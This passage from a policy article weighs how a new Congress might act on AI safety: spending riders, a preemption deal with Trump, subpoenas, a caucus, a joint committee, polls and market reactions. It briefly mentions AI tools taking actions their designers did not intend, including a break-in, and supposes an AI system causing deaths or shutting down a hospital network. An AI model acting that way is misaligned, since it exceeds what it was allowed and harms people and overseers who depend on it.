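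Congress could also use a spending bill, which can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. Since 2014, for example, Congress has barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws, even though marijuana remained illegal under federal law. A similar clause could stop the department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws. This would give Pritzker part of what he wants without creating any federal AI rules. But the clause would have to be renewed regularly, and it would not prevent a company such as xAI from suing a state on its own.

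Spending bills could also raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the June House draft would have done. With more staff and computing power, the center could test more models, but developers could refuse to take part unless Congress also made testing mandatory.

### A deal with Trump

If Trump supported a bill, Congress would not need a two-thirds vote to override a veto. His administration has asked Congress since March 2026 for a national law that preempts conflicting state rules. The obvious deal would give him that preemption in return for federal duties on frontier developers, much as the July FRONTIER Act does.

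The vote counts might make a deal tempting to congressional leaders. If 60 House Democrats refused to vote for any bill that preempts state law, the other 200 would need 18 Republicans to pass one, far fewer than a veto override would require. If 15 of the 56 Senate Democrats also refused, ending debate there would take 19 Republicans. Those Republican votes should be easier to find once the president has endorsed the bill.

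Such a bill would be a partial defeat for Pritzker. It could make most of the Illinois duties national, or replace them with stronger ones, but also take away his state's power to add to them. A narrower deal that preempted only state rules on testing models might suit him better, because Illinois could probably keep its audit. The industry would get less from that deal.

Democrats could also start from the White House accord and make its voluntary measures binding. Trump might find it harder to oppose duties he had already asked the companies to accept. But a law that only copied the accord would not require companies to report incidents to the government.

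Trump gave little sign of compromising after the election. On 6 November, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, Claims Journal reported, but he offered no details.

### Hearings and document requests

The change of majority will matter soonest in investigations of AI companies, which Congress can conduct without passing a law. Pritzker asked for hearings on AI safety in September, when Republicans controlled every committee. From January, Democrats can choose the hearing subjects and witnesses.

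In October, Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. They asked each company to describe its security practices and report cases in which its AI tools had done things their designers did not intend.

The second request is broader than the Illinois reporting rules because it covers any unintended action, including a break-in that hurt nobody. But in October the companies could decline to answer, because members of the minority cannot force them to. A committee with a Democratic majority can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

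A subpoena can also be hard to enforce. If a witness refuses to comply, the House can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to bring charges. The House could also sue to enforce the subpoena, but that often takes many months. Companies still have a reason to cooperate, because a public refusal would look bad while Congress was deciding how strictly to regulate them.

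At a Senate hearing in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken some of the company's powerful AI chips to China, according to an Associated Press report on Broadband Breakfast. Safety hearings could produce similar admissions about warnings that executives dismissed or incidents they never disclosed, but they could not impose a fine or require a company to change a model.

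### A caucus and a joint committee

Moran, Beyer and the California Democrat George Whitesides are launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Newsweek describes as the first congressional caucus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides wants "smart, targeted solutions" rather than doing nothing or banning AI altogether. As a voluntary group of members, the caucus can draft bills and look for supporters but cannot issue subpoenas or send legislation to the floor.

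Slotkin wants something more powerful, a committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. That committee could write legislation and send it to both chambers, whereas most joint committees only study a subject or supervise an office. It also had access to secret information about the nuclear program.

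One reason for a joint committee is that responsibility for AI is split among several committees. In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Each could claim a say over different parts of the bill, and the Senate would have its own committees. A joint committee could bring this work together and build a staff who understood the technology.

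Critics came to see the atomic energy committee as too close to the industry it supervised, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee that depended on a few companies for information could have the same problem. Creating one would also require existing committees to give up some of their power, which their chairs rarely want to do. But Congress could set it up by a resolution of both chambers, which Trump could not veto because it would not go to the president.

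### Public opinion

Polls give Democrats a good argument for acting. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should set safety guardrails for AI, and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A Reuters poll published in October found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough and wanted new government regulations.

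Newsweek gives the Quinnipiac figures without the sample size, dates or exact questions, and Reuters summarized its own poll in November without percentages. The results are therefore better evidence of broad concern than of support for a particular bill. A voter who trusts the White House accord and one who wants to ban superintelligence could both agree with "guardrails." The reported answers also do not show whether people want federal rules to replace state ones.

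Accounts also differ on how much AI affected the election. Sanders called it "a major campaign issue all over the country." *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) says AI was rarely the headline issue. Both could be right if candidates often discussed AI while voters cared more about other things. In that case, a Republican in Congress would have less to fear from opposing a safety bill than the 91% figure suggests.

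### The fall in technology shares

Technology shares fell sharply on Thursday, 5 November, two days after the election. Reuters attributed the fall to concerns that the new Congress would slow AI development and that the enormous spending on AI would not bring sufficient returns. European and Asian markets fell further on Friday, although futures pointed to a modest recovery for the technology-heavy Nasdaq index.

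Smith and her co-authors put the sell-off in the days after the midterms at $2.5 trillion. They describe a historic loss for the "Magnificent Seven," a group of large technology companies that includes Nvidia, Apple, Meta and Alphabet.

The two reasons Reuters gave for the $2.5 trillion fall are hard to separate, because rules that delayed new models would also delay the returns on data centers already under construction. Investors may also have expected other policies from a Democratic Congress, such as making data centers pay more for electricity. The fall is therefore not a reliable measure of what the market expects AI safety laws to cost. Even so, it gives opponents of regulation a simple argument, since many Americans hold these shares in their retirement accounts.

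### Will Congress pass an AI law?

Mills thinks that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate." His argument depends partly on a crisis, which he said could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. An AI system that caused deaths or shut down a hospital network might persuade 11 Republican senators to support a bill. But nobody can predict when such an event would happen, and a law written hurriedly afterward might focus narrowly on that event.

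O'Connor also expects "some congressional action on safety" and told AI leaders to start building up their internal controls. She saw support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and reports on safety frameworks and incidents. Smith and her co-authors think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but do not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws.

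Reuters was more cautious and wrote that any legislation would face steep odds while Trump remains in office. After Amodei predicted "an intense time for AI legislation" and promised to campaign for strong guardrails, Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, replied, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He said that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns.

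Massie's complaint has some basis in Illinois, where Anthropic helped shape a law that applies to the company. But AI companies and their executives have also paid for opposing campaigns, as they did in the Illinois primaries, so Congress could not please all of its donors. His argument is more useful for predicting what a law might contain than whether one will pass. Companies that expect some regulation have good reason to support a bill whose requirements they already meet, especially if it protects them from stricter state laws.

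The optimists and the sceptics are partly talking about different outcomes. O'Connor's "some congressional action" could include hearings, a larger testing budget or a clause in a defense bill, none of which needs 67 senators to vote against the president. A separate law with mandatory audits and no preemption would need those votes unless Trump signed it or let it take effect without his signature.
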